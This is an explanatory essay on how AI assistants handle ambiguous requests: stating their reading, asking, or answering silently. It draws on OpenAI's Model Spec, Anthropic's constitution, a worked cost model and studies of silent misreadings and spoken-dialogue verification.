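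Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask. A company may run one overnight on thousands of documents, and in Claude Code, the helper agents that Claude delegates parts of a job to cannot use the tool for asking the user questions. The main agent can ask for them before it delegates, and a developer can have the program save its work, shut down and resume when the user replies. Neither helps if a helper discovers the ambiguity at three in the morning and the results are due at eight. The helper then has to choose a reading, and the most it can do for the user is record its choice.

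Many ambiguities are also too small to be worth a question. If a user asked for popular colleges in Rochester and the assistant replied with three questions, about the state, the meaning of "popular" and whether to include two-year colleges, the user would probably go back to a search engine. The state matters most, because the wrong one makes the whole list useless. The assistant could ask only about the state, then note above the list that it ranked the colleges by enrolment and left out two-year ones.

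## The case for stating the reading and answering anyway

Stating the reading lets people correct a misunderstanding without making everyone answer a question first. If an assistant heads its list "Popular colleges in Rochester, New York", a student who meant Rochester, Minnesota can see the mistake and write back. A stated reading can also show people that their request was ambiguous. Someone who asks when West Germany won the World Cup and is told "1974, the second of its three wins" gets an answer and learns that the question has more than one. The reading also stays with the answer, so if the student forwards the list to his parents, they can see which Rochester it covers without having seen the chat.

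Honesty is another reason to state the reading, even though guessing silently isn't lying. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to be forthright about their knowledge and actions, especially about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A student in Minnesota would probably be surprised to learn that the assistant had picked New York for him.

### OpenAI's rule and its examples

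In a section of the same version called "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", OpenAI assumes that an assistant rarely knows everything about what the user wants. The assistant should first try to fill the gaps from context, files or the web. If it is still unsure, it should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so OpenAI suggests that the assistant may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. But some wrong assumptions do lasting damage, such as one that leads the assistant to send an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

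OpenAI's default is to answer. Unless a wrong assumption would cost too much, or the task is too ambiguous or difficult, the assistant should "take a stab" at the request and tell the user what further information would help. The company illustrates the rule with examples of good and bad replies:

| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Colleges in Rochester, New York, and an invitation to say if the user meant another Rochester | A question about which Rochester |
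| The roster of the Giants | A question naming three teams, or the San Francisco roster if memory shows that the user is a fan | The San Francisco roster without any such evidence |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Questions about the tone and about shared memories | A generic card |
| A translation of Python code into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply | The code, with a comment that it is for Node.js | A question about where the code will run |

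An assistant can state its interpretation in a code comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the code. This addresses the objection that extra words can break software that reads the reply. In the code example, the assistant uses a comment to state its assumption that the code will run in Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. An assistant can also put a comment in a database query.

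The assistant has hardly any reading to state for the Valentine's card request. It could write "I'm assuming you want something romantic", but it would still know nothing about the husband. Even so, OpenAI's default would let it write a short draft and ask for details in the same message, which might suit a user in a hurry.

The Giants example is harder to reconcile with the Rochester one. The rejected reply names the San Francisco Giants in its first sentence, just as the approved Rochester reply names New York. The main difference is that the Rochester reply ends by inviting a correction. OpenAI may have considered how likely each guess was to be right, since plenty of people who ask about the Giants mean New York's football team, whereas New York's Rochester is the larger city and has more colleges. But a football fan given a list of baseball pitchers will notice the mistake at once, while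 a student may not notice that a list of colleges is for the wrong state. If the user's chance of catching the mistake mattered most, the assistant would have more reason to guess about the Giants than about Rochester.

In another example, OpenAI thinks a visible guess is not enough. A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for the name of the medicine and rejects the reply "It looks like ibuprofen", even though that reply shows the user what the assistant has assumed.

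An assistant can also make a wrong guess less harmful. When a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants it to offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If it misjudges which emails count as promotional, the user can get them back.

For bigger jobs, the assistant can list its assumptions in one request for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks it to plan and book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, it lists what it intends to do, including "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether this sounds right. The user had mentioned none of these, but he can approve the whole list or correct what is wrong instead of answering a question about each.

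All this is only a default. OpenAI classes the section on assumptions as a guideline, its weakest kind of instruction, so users and developers can override it implicitly. A user who asks for a one-word answer has probably overridden it.

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

OpenAI didn't always put stated assumptions first. It published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, according to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the draft's default behaviours in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. One has the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", which doesn't mention assumptions.

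In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) changed the heading to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This version included the Rochester, Giants, Valentine's card and code examples. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI attributed the update as a whole to outside feedback and its own research.

By October 2025 the section dealt more with actions. In February, one of the assistant's options was to answer on "the most likely interpretation". By October, that option had become making informed guesses or taking "safe, conservative actions" that limit irreversible harm. OpenAI had also added that the assistant should tell the user about steps the request logically requires, without needing to wait for approval, but should ask before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. These changes probably date from September 2025, when OpenAI added principles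 for agents that act in the world.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec at least twice in 2026. In August it clarified how models should handle requests that rest on false or unsupported premises, and removed guidance it considered outdated for models that reason before they answer. It made a much larger revision in October, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and so must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want.

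Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in practice. By his account, a model should now answer an ambiguous question by covering every possibility if it can, and should ask for clarification as needed. When it uses what it knows about a user, it should do so silently or naturally where possible.

Advising models to cover every reading, or to use saved details about the user, could make stated interpretations less common. A model that covers every reading has no single interpretation to state. A model with access to a user's earlier question about bus routes in Minnesota might answer a request for colleges by listing ones there without saying so. Putting "Minnesota" in the heading would be just as natural, and it is safer because the user may have asked about the buses for a friend.

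In another passage of the October revision, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would be substituting its own judgement for the person's. OpenAI has more serious cases in mind than the Rochester one, such as a user who may come to regret an angry email. But the warning still gives an assistant good reason to say so whenever it answers something other than what the user literally asked.

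### Anthropic's guidance for Claude

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude, and the reasons for them. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz says the Model Spec sets rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue.

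In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider people's unstated goals and standards. Its guidance on long autonomous tasks comes closest to recommending that Claude state its interpretation. Waiting for a person to respond can waste a lot of time, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question, or make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working in the meantime.

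OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to look past the literal words of a request and to keep working where they safely can. But a developer can look up what OpenAI wanted for "Rochester", while Anthropic leaves more of these decisions to Claude's judgement.

### Plans that the user can interrupt

If an assistant states its reading at the top of a finished answer and the reading is wrong, the work has already been wasted. GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start, which may prevent this waste. OpenAI says the plan helps users get a result closer to what they need "without additional turns". This plan is closer to implicit verification than the research agent's plan is, because a user who is happy with it doesn't have to do anything.

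The plan has to name the reading, though, as in "Compare colleges in Rochester, New York", and the user has to be watching. Late corrections did little good in Gulati and colleagues' tests with software tools, so a plan is probably much less useful to someone who starts a long task and comes back an hour later.

### Where to put the statement

In the approved Rochester reply, the assistant names New York in the first line and, after the list, invites the user to say if he meant somewhere else. The first line is more useful because the user can see it before reading the list and can stop the assistant if it is still writing.

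OpenAI's wording makes the invitation less useful because the assistant offers more information about any of the colleges before it mentions a different Rochester. The assistant could leave out that offer, which resembles the "If you want…" phrases that OpenAI set out to reduce in March 2026 and makes the mention of a different Rochester easier to miss. OpenAI is still shortening replies. On the day it published the October revision, it also made GPT-6's answers more concise for people using ChatGPT without paying full price or without signing in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

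Stating the reading at the end lets users who agree with it get their answer first and skip the rest. But a user who meant something else may read the whole answer before finding out, or may stop after the first few lines and never find out. In its February 2025 guidance on expressing uncertainty, OpenAI allowed the assistant to put a qualifier either near the part it affects or at the end. That works for doubts about a fact, but the user needs to know sooner if the assistant may have answered the wrong question.

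When an assumption affects only part of an answer, the assistant should state it in that part. If only one table in a report uses fiscal quarters, the best place to say so is the table's heading. Readers will see the label there when they look up a figure, whereas they could easily forget a note at the top of a ten-page report by page eight. Anyone who copies the table will also copy the label.

Long tasks can involve dozens of assumptions. OpenAI recommends that assistants give the key points about their actions' side effects up front and provide a fuller record on request. An agent could treat its assumptions the same way, starting with the two or three that would most change the result.

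### A comparison of costs

OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh downsides but doesn't put numbers on them. Suppose a user who gets a wrong answer either catches the mistake and asks again, or relies on the answer and loses time later. The values below are hypothetical, and all downsides are measured in seconds of the user's time. The catch rate is the share of misreadings that the user notices and corrects.

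| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant's guess is right | p | 0.9 |
| Cost of a misreading that the user doesn't catch | L | varies |
| Cost of a misreading that the user catches | r | 20 |
| Cost of reading the statement | s | 3 |
| Catch rate without a statement | d₀ | 0.3 |
| Catch rate with a statement | d | 0.5 |
| Cost of a clarifying question | q | 15 |
| Chance of a misreading even after asking | e | 0.02 |

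A silent answer costs nothing extra when the guess is right. When it is wrong, the user pays r if he catches the mistake and L if he doesn't. A stated interpretation costs every user s seconds but raises the catch rate from d₀ to d. A question costs every user q seconds and leaves only a small chance of a misreading. The average costs are:

- Answering silently: (1 − p)(d₀r + (1 − d₀)L)
- Stating the reading: s + (1 − p)(dr + (1 − d)L)
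- Asking first: q + eL

The best choice depends on how much harm an uncaught misreading does:

| Cost of an uncaught misreading | Answering silently | Stating the reading | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | **4.1** | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| 200 seconds | 14.6 | **14.0** | 19.0 |
| 600 seconds | 42.6 | 34.0 | **27.0** |

Stating the reading takes the least time overall when an uncaught misreading would waste between about three and six minutes. If it would waste less, the three seconds the statement takes from every user add up to more time than it saves. If it would waste more, asking a question is better, because too many users miss the mistake even when the reading is stated.

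Comparisons like this are much older than chatbots. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000), by Tim Paek and Horvitz, extended this approach to conversation by treating grounding as a series of decisions.

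The formulas also give a simple test of when a statement is better than silence:

s < (1 − p)(d − d₀)(L − r)

Stating the reading is worthwhile only if the time it takes to read the statement is less than the chance of a misreading, times how much the statement raises the chance that the user catches it, times the time the user saves by catching it. If the assistant guesses right 99 times in 100, catching a misreading has to save the user more than 25 minutes to justify a statement that takes three seconds to read. An assistant therefore shouldn't state its reading of a request that has only one sensible meaning.

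When the guess is much less certain, say right only 60 per cent of the time, stating the reading is never the option that wastes the least time. Silence is best if an uncaught misreading loses less than about 48 seconds, and asking is best if it loses more. This gives some support to OpenAI's preference for asking a question in the Giants example, if the odds are that close.

An answer that covers both readings can take less time overall than any of the other three options. If a second list of colleges takes ten seconds to read and rules out a misreading, covering both is fastest when an uncaught mistake would waste more than about 134 seconds. That includes every case in which stating the reading would otherwise be fastest. If the second list takes 30 seconds to read, covering both is fastest only when a mistake would waste more than 750 seconds. Stating the reading is therefore most useful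 when a second answer would be long, as with a report or a piece of software.

The calculation also understates the value of an early statement for long tasks, because it uses the same correction time with or without one. Suppose that correcting a finished report takes the user half an hour and correcting the plan takes a minute. If the chance of a misreading is the same and the user catches half of the misreadings in the plan instead of the report, this saves an average of 87 seconds per request.

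The result is most sensitive to the catch rate. This is the range in which stating the reading beats both silence and asking, with everything else as in the original example:

| Catch rate with a statement | Stating is cheapest when an uncaught misreading costs |
|---|---|
| 40% | never |
| 50% | 170 to 367 seconds |
| 70% | 95 to 1,060 seconds |
| 90% | more than 70 seconds |

If a statement of the reading raises the share of misreadings caught from 30 to only 40 per cent, it is never the best choice, because whenever it is better than answering without one, asking a question is better still. The share caught has to reach a little over 41 per cent before a statement can be the best choice. At 90 per cent, a statement leaves fewer misreadings uncaught than a question does, so asking is never the best choice.

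A shorter statement can be worthwhile at a lower catch rate. If the assistant only adds "New York" to a heading, and this takes one second to read, stating the reading is the best option between 120 and 330 seconds even with a catch rate of 40 per cent. But users may overlook two words in a heading more easily than a full sentence, so shortening the statement may also lower the catch rate.

Stating the reading also does little for users who would have noticed a misreading anyway, such as a football fan who gets a list of pitchers.

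## How often assistants act on a wrong reading without saying so

In the earlier comparison, we assumed that an assistant guesses the user's meaning correctly nine times in ten. The true rate is hard to measure because only users know what they meant, and they often say nothing when an assistant misunderstands them. Researchers have studied it indirectly by searching chat logs for answers that missed the point and by removing details from requests to see what assistants do.

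### Failures that users don't mention

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to assess 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish them. The model labelled 63 per cent of the conversations as having failed in some way. Of these failures, 79 per cent were invisible, meaning the user did not catch the problem or react to it. Another 12 per cent were visible, as when a user complained or corrected the assistant. In the remaining 9 per cent, the user caught some problems and missed others.

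Potts and Sudhof describe a type of failure, the silent mismatch, that is very close to a silent misreading. The assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither of them remarks on it. This was among the three most common types, each of which outnumbered all 7,632 visible failures combined. The model therefore found a silent mismatch in more than 7.6 per cent of all conversations, which is roughly in line with one misreading in ten. The comparison is loose because a conversation can contain several requests, and because the count leaves out misreadings that users corrected and includes clear requests that the assistant got wrong.

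The best reply depends on how often the assistant misreads requests. In the comparison, which assumed one misreading in ten requests, stating the reading took the least time overall when an uncaught misreading wasted between about 3 and 6 minutes. At one in twenty, with the other values unchanged, that range would be about 5 to 38 minutes.

Many failures may be invisible only because the conversation stopped. In the sample for an earlier version of the paper, 63.5 per cent of conversations contained a single message from the user. The log of such a conversation looks the same whether the user believed a bad answer or gave up. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations in which the user wrote again, the invisible share fell from 79 to 50 per cent, so even users who kept writing passed over half of the failures.

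According to the earlier version, visible failures were unusually common in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to check and many of the people asking for it are experts.

### How far to trust the tags

The failure rate depends heavily on the criteria the model uses for tagging. In the earlier version, which had a different tagging scheme and a larger sample, Potts and Sudhof reported failures in only 18 per cent of conversations. The share of failures that users didn't mention was almost the same as in the later version, at 78 per cent. Their finding that users don't mention most failures is therefore more reliable than any of their failure rates.

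The tagging model also has to infer from the log what the user wanted, so it can make the same mistake as the assistant. If both take "Rochester" to mean the city in New York, the tagging model won't flag a list of colleges there, even if the user meant the city in Minnesota. Tagging can catch answers that are clearly irrelevant, but it will tend to miss the misreadings that are hardest for users to spot.

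Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement on the silent mismatch was moderate, with a kappa of 0.60 when annotators had both the conversation and a list of tags describing it, and 0.50 when they had only the conversation. Kappa was only 0.20 for a narrower tag, "silent assumption", and about as low for whether an assistant had stated its interpretation. Annotators gave the same verdict on silent assumptions 81 per cent of the time, but the kappa score implies that they would have agreed about 76 per cent of the time by chance alone.

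Most of the WildChat replies came from models that are now old, so Potts and Sudhof had 2026 models answer requests from the logs:

| Share of conversations | Original replies | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in some way | 41.7% | under 10% |
| Tagged as answering without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Tagged as making a silent assumption | 15.8% | 10.0% |

Failures fell by more than three quarters, but silent assumptions fell by only about a third. Newer models apparently still fill gaps without comment but do it better, which helps the case for answering without first stating how they read the request. However, agreement on the silent-assumption tag was so low that its figures are only a rough guide.

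The improvement is also larger than Potts and Sudhof's earlier work would suggest. They had Claude Opus 4.6 examine about 1,000 failures, and it rated 94 per cent as likely to persist with a more capable model, mainly because they came from the assistant's behaviour rather than a lack of ability. The habit of answering without clarifying has indeed persisted more than the failures have.

Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because each new model wrote only one reply to a recorded request, with no user there to object. The replay also can't show whether a newer model would have recovered from a misreading later in the conversation.

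### How often requests leave something out

An assistant only has to guess what a request means if the request is ambiguous. The best-known count of ambiguous questions comes from AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that researchers checked for multiple readings in 2020. More than half had several plausible answers. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The share of questions that would puzzle a listener is much lower. If a new version of a film came out last month, for instance, most people who ask about the film mean that version.

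Dutta and colleagues, whose tests gave every reading equal weight, took their general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA. On that basis, a model that always chose the same valid reading would be right the first time in 31 per cent of the general-knowledge conversations, 42 per cent of the database ones and 33 per cent of the chart ones. The actual shares of conversations free of wrong assumptions and poor questions were:

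| Task | One fixed valid reading | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 31% | 32% | 31% |
| Database queries | 42% | 36% | 38% |
| Charts | 33% | 20% | 19% |

On general-knowledge questions, both models did about as well as a fixed guess could. On charts they did much worse than a fixed guess could, so they must often have drawn charts that matched none of the readings in the test. A chart involves more choices than a question about a film, and a model can get one wrong while getting the rest right.

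Real requests can be vaguer still when they come with a picture. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean online communities. One person had taken down a hook and asked how to remove the part left behind. The researchers rewrote every question to include what the user had left unsaid, such as that this part was a metal fitting from a white ceiling hanger. With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48.0 to 57.6 per cent, and that of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. Letting GPT-5 search the web when answering the original questions raised its score less than rewriting them did.

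These gains partly reflect information added in the rewriting. GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions with access to the web, and people corrected its work. A question about "those 3 baby dragons" became one that named the game and the quest they appear in, so the model was given a description of what is in the picture as well as a clearer request. The researchers had also removed questions that earlier models found easy, so the figures don't show how much people usually lose by being vague. They do suggest that larger models are better at working out what a user left unsaid.

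### How often people and models check their understanding

Researchers have also counted how often assistants engage in grounding, which means establishing that they and the user understand each other. An assistant that rarely checks what the user means will presumably act on more misreadings.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied 300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English or tried to persuade them to donate to charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more about something already understood, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human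 ones to contain one of these.

The people also seldom asked clarifying questions. Teachers asked them in 3.8 per cent of their messages and emotional supporters in 3.1 per cent, while the corresponding figures for the model were 0.6 per cent and zero. Most of the gap between the people and the model therefore came from follow-up questions and acknowledgements, neither of which shows a user how the assistant read an ambiguous request.

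The researchers compared two versions of the open model Mistral, one of which had been trained on people's preferences between replies. That version asked follow-up questions in 16 per cent of messages, compared with 20 per cent for the other, but asked clarifying questions slightly more often, in 0.9 per cent compared with 0.5. This only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that preference training makes models do less to establish common ground with users.

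Two years later, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied real use in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025). They labelled messages in WildChat and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. This time they also counted replies that went beyond the request, and users' attempts to fix a misunderstanding by correcting the assistant, rewording the request or starting again.

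Users clarified in 6 per cent of their messages, compared with 2 per cent for the models, and asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions. The models wrote more than the user had asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, whereas people playing the assistant did so in 5 per cent. A long answer may cover the reading the user wanted, but the user has to find it.

The threefold gap compares the models with their own users, not with human assistants. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their messages, yet their users corrected or reworded something in only about 7 per cent of messages, compared with about 23 per cent for the models' users. This difference may come from the different tasks, and the researchers warn against direct comparison. But it suggests that people can avoid misunderstandings without asking many clarifying questions.

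Some failures that go unnoticed in one conversation show up in the next. Among people who used WildChat more than once, 10.7 per cent of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour. Someone reading only the first conversation would think the user had let the failure pass, so Potts and Sudhof's invisible share probably includes some of these cases.

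Users who had just tried to fix a misunderstanding were also more likely to do so in their next message. In WildChat, the chance that a message tried to fix a misunderstanding started at 12 per cent and rose to 30 per cent if the user's previous message had done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, and an uncorrected misreading could spoil the answers that build on it. But the same pattern would appear if some requests were hard or some users were fussy, so the figures don't show that preventing the first misunderstanding would prevent the rest.

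The researchers turned some of the WildChat requests into a test called Rifts, which measures whether a model asks a question when it should. The models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the expected kind of question in about 2 per cent of the cases that called for one and correctly refrained in 96 per cent of the cases that didn't. But the researchers chose the requests with a program that predicted whether users would run into trouble, and its predictions were only modestly better than chance. Models also get no credit on the test for stating their interpretation and then answering.

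### Whether models know they are guessing

A model may answer an ambiguous question without comment because it doesn't detect the ambiguity, or because it detects it and answers anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tried to separate these two causes. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. In the first setting, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each was ambiguous. In the third, another model recorded whether each response contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal.

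These are the results for six of the models, without any retrieved documents:

| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions where it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
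| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

Most of the models could identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but they hardly ever asked what the user meant. Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't show it.

The middle column suggests that "recognise" is too strong a word. GPT-4.1 also classified about half of the clear questions as ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with clarifying questions most often, and did so slightly more often when the original question was clear. If these models had stated their interpretation whenever they classified a question as ambiguous, many of the statements would have been unnecessary, and a model that did this for nearly every question would annoy its users.

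Both models asked about ambiguous questions even less often when they were given retrieved documents. With Wikipedia passages in front of it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, up from 55, yet the share it asked about fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. GPT-4o correctly judged 62 per cent, down from 80, and stopped asking altogether. Su and Cardie think models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, without considering whether it has more than one. This is worrying for assistants that search the web before replying, because they may find a good source for the wrong reading.

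All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the prompt in the first setting told them to answer. The study also gives little evidence of how often a model discloses its guess. An assistant that replied "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" would have told the user which film it meant, but the judge would have recorded this as an ordinary answer. The low rates in the last column therefore don't mean that all the other answers were silent guesses.

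### What research agents do with incomplete questions

Wen and colleagues did count stated assumptions in their October 2026 study of research agents. They tested two agents built for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, and a third that combined GPT-5.4 with search tools. The questions came from three existing test sets, and the researchers made incomplete versions by removing or blurring one kind of information at a time:

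- Scope, meaning the time, place, population or field, such as "during the COVID-19 pandemic" in a question about home delivery of HIV drugs.
- Terminology, by putting a general word in place of an exact one, such as "pain relievers" for "NSAIDs".
- Preferences about the answer, such as a request for a detailed comparison of strengths and weaknesses.

In the junior researchers' own conversations, 45 per cent of the incomplete first questions lacked scope, 37 per cent lacked exact terms and 33 per cent lacked preferences. Some lacked more than one of these.

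Another model then scored each report on how well it answered the original, complete question. These are the average scores out of 100 on the largest of the three test sets:

| Version of the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.1 | 61.0 | 84.0 |
| Without preferences | 69.4 | 49.6 | 76.3 |
| Without scope | 61.5 | 46.6 | 68.1 |
| With vague terms | 56.5 | 44.9 | 62.4 |
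| All three missing | 29.4 | 21.5 | 33.4 |

The row on preferences covers only 27 questions, and removing preferences often made no significant difference on the other test sets. Removing everything reduced scores by a quarter to a half on those sets and by more than 60 per cent on this one.

The bottom row is evidence of how far a report can drift from what the user had in mind. It is not a fair measure of skill, because no agent could have recovered everything the researchers removed. DR Tulu scored 83 when asked about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, it wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood and scored 42. Someone who had only heard of the drug might not notice the change of subject, though a surgeon would.

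Missing details don't always matter. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu's answer still covered moderate-to-severe cases and kept its perfect score.

Citation quality barely changed, though it was not high to begin with. With everything removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50.5 to 50.9 per cent for DR Tulu and from 70.9 to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. Neither change was statistically significant.

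The searches changed more. When the question was incomplete, the agents used fewer of the user's words in their search terms. In most cases they also used more words that weren't in the question, their earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents fill the gaps with what they learned in training. When the question lacked several details, agents also found more new documents, but didn't make more use of them in later searches.

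The researchers sorted the agents' responses into three classes. In "Ask", the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering. In "Assume", it recognised that something was missing, stated an assumption and carried on. In "Unaware", it showed no sign of noticing. The shares below are for questions with all the missing details removed at once, and each range covers the three test sets:

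| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

In almost every case, the agents most often said nothing about the missing details, even when the question had lost most of them. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in less than 2 per cent of cases on every test set. The agents may have told users even less than the table suggests, because the researchers considered the agents' reasoning as well as their reports. Users may never see an assumption that appears only in the reasoning.

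However, the "Unaware" class includes some sensible behaviour, such as covering moderate-to-severe eczema in an answer without saying so. The class therefore measures how often agents gave no warning of a gap, but not how often a warning would have been useful.

If agents state assumptions mainly when a gap is hard, as Wen and colleagues suggest, that could explain all of the larger quality loss in the "Assume" class. Suppose a hard gap always lowers a report's score by 40 points and an easy one by 10, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If there are 100 of each, and the agent states an assumption for 50 of the hard gaps and 10 of the easy ones, the reports with stated assumptions will lose 35 points on average and the others about 21, so stating assumptions will look harmful even though it made no difference.

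For example, one question given to DR Tulu originally asked how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap worms. The researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", so searching could not reveal which species they meant. DR Tulu wrote that it was interpreting the nets in "two closely related, evidence-rich systems" and discussed several kinds of fungus. Its score fell from 75 to 25. It would have lost many of those points even if it hadn't stated its interpretation, but a biologist who read that statement could have replied with the species name.

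To test whether stating an assumption helps, researchers would have to give an agent the same incomplete questions with and without an instruction to state its assumptions, then let people respond to the reports.

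## Whether people catch a misreading when it is shown to them

A stated interpretation helps a misunderstood user only if he reads it, sees that it is wrong and writes back. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from automated telephone systems, which routinely read callers' requests back to them. Researchers could compare what the system read back with what the caller had said, and count the errors that callers didn't correct.

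### Errors that callers let pass

Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), analysed 449 calls to RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. RoomLine used both explicit and implicit verification. It also mentioned dates and times when it reported its results, though these mentions were not intended as verification.

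| How RoomLine showed what it had understood | Example | Wrong details corrected at once | Right details "corrected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit verification | "Did you say 10 a.m.?" | 250 of 279 (90%) | 0 of 1,159 |
| Implicit verification | "Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" | 111 of 229 (48%) | 2 of 554 |
| Mention in passing | "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m." | 138 of 457 (30%) | 11 of 2,725 |

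Callers corrected nine in ten errors when RoomLine asked them to confirm a detail, but only about half when it went straight on to its next question. The latter rate is close to the 50 per cent assumed for a stated interpretation in the cost comparison. Callers corrected fewer than a third of the errors that RoomLine mentioned in passing. They almost never objected to something RoomLine had understood correctly.

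The three groups of errors are not strictly comparable. RoomLine usually chose between explicit and implicit verification based on its confidence level, and chose at random only one time in five. Callers may also have already heard some of the errors in the last row and decided to ignore them.

Callers ignored some errors on purpose. If RoomLine wrongly noted that someone wanted a whiteboard, the caller had little reason to object, because they could still book a suitable room. Bohus examined the 118 wrong implicit verifications that callers didn't correct at once. Callers corrected 49 of these later in the call, and 47 of those 49 would have stopped them from completing their task. Only 14 errors of that kind were never corrected.

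By the end of the call, callers had corrected 70 per cent of the wrong implicit verifications, and at least three-quarters of those that mattered. This is encouraging for stated interpretations, because a user loses nothing by ignoring a misreading that makes no difference to him. But RoomLine's callers stayed on the line until they had booked a room, which gave them more chances to notice an error than the one a student has when he reads a list of colleges and closes the chat.

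### An error in its own sentence

While Bohus studied errors that RoomLine made by itself, Zou (2020) planted errors in an experiment for *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents*, a master's thesis from the University of Gothenburg. Each of 22 people had two short telephone conversations with an automated system. It asked for the month, the date and the time in one conversation, and for the day of the week, morning or afternoon, and the time in the other. The system always repeated the first answer correctly and the second wrongly, so a caller who had just said "26th" would hear "1st".

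In one conversation, the wrong detail came in a short statement before the next question, as in "OK, 1st. What time is it now?" In the other, it was part of the question, as in "What time is it on 1st?" Sixteen callers reacted to the error in the separate statement and 11 to the error inside the question. The five callers who reacted to only one of their two errors all reacted to the one in the separate statement. If the wording made no difference, all five would still react to the same type of error about one time in 16, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive.

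Fifteen of the 22 callers also preferred the system that used the separate statement. They rated it slightly more natural and slightly easier to talk to, though neither difference was statistically significant.

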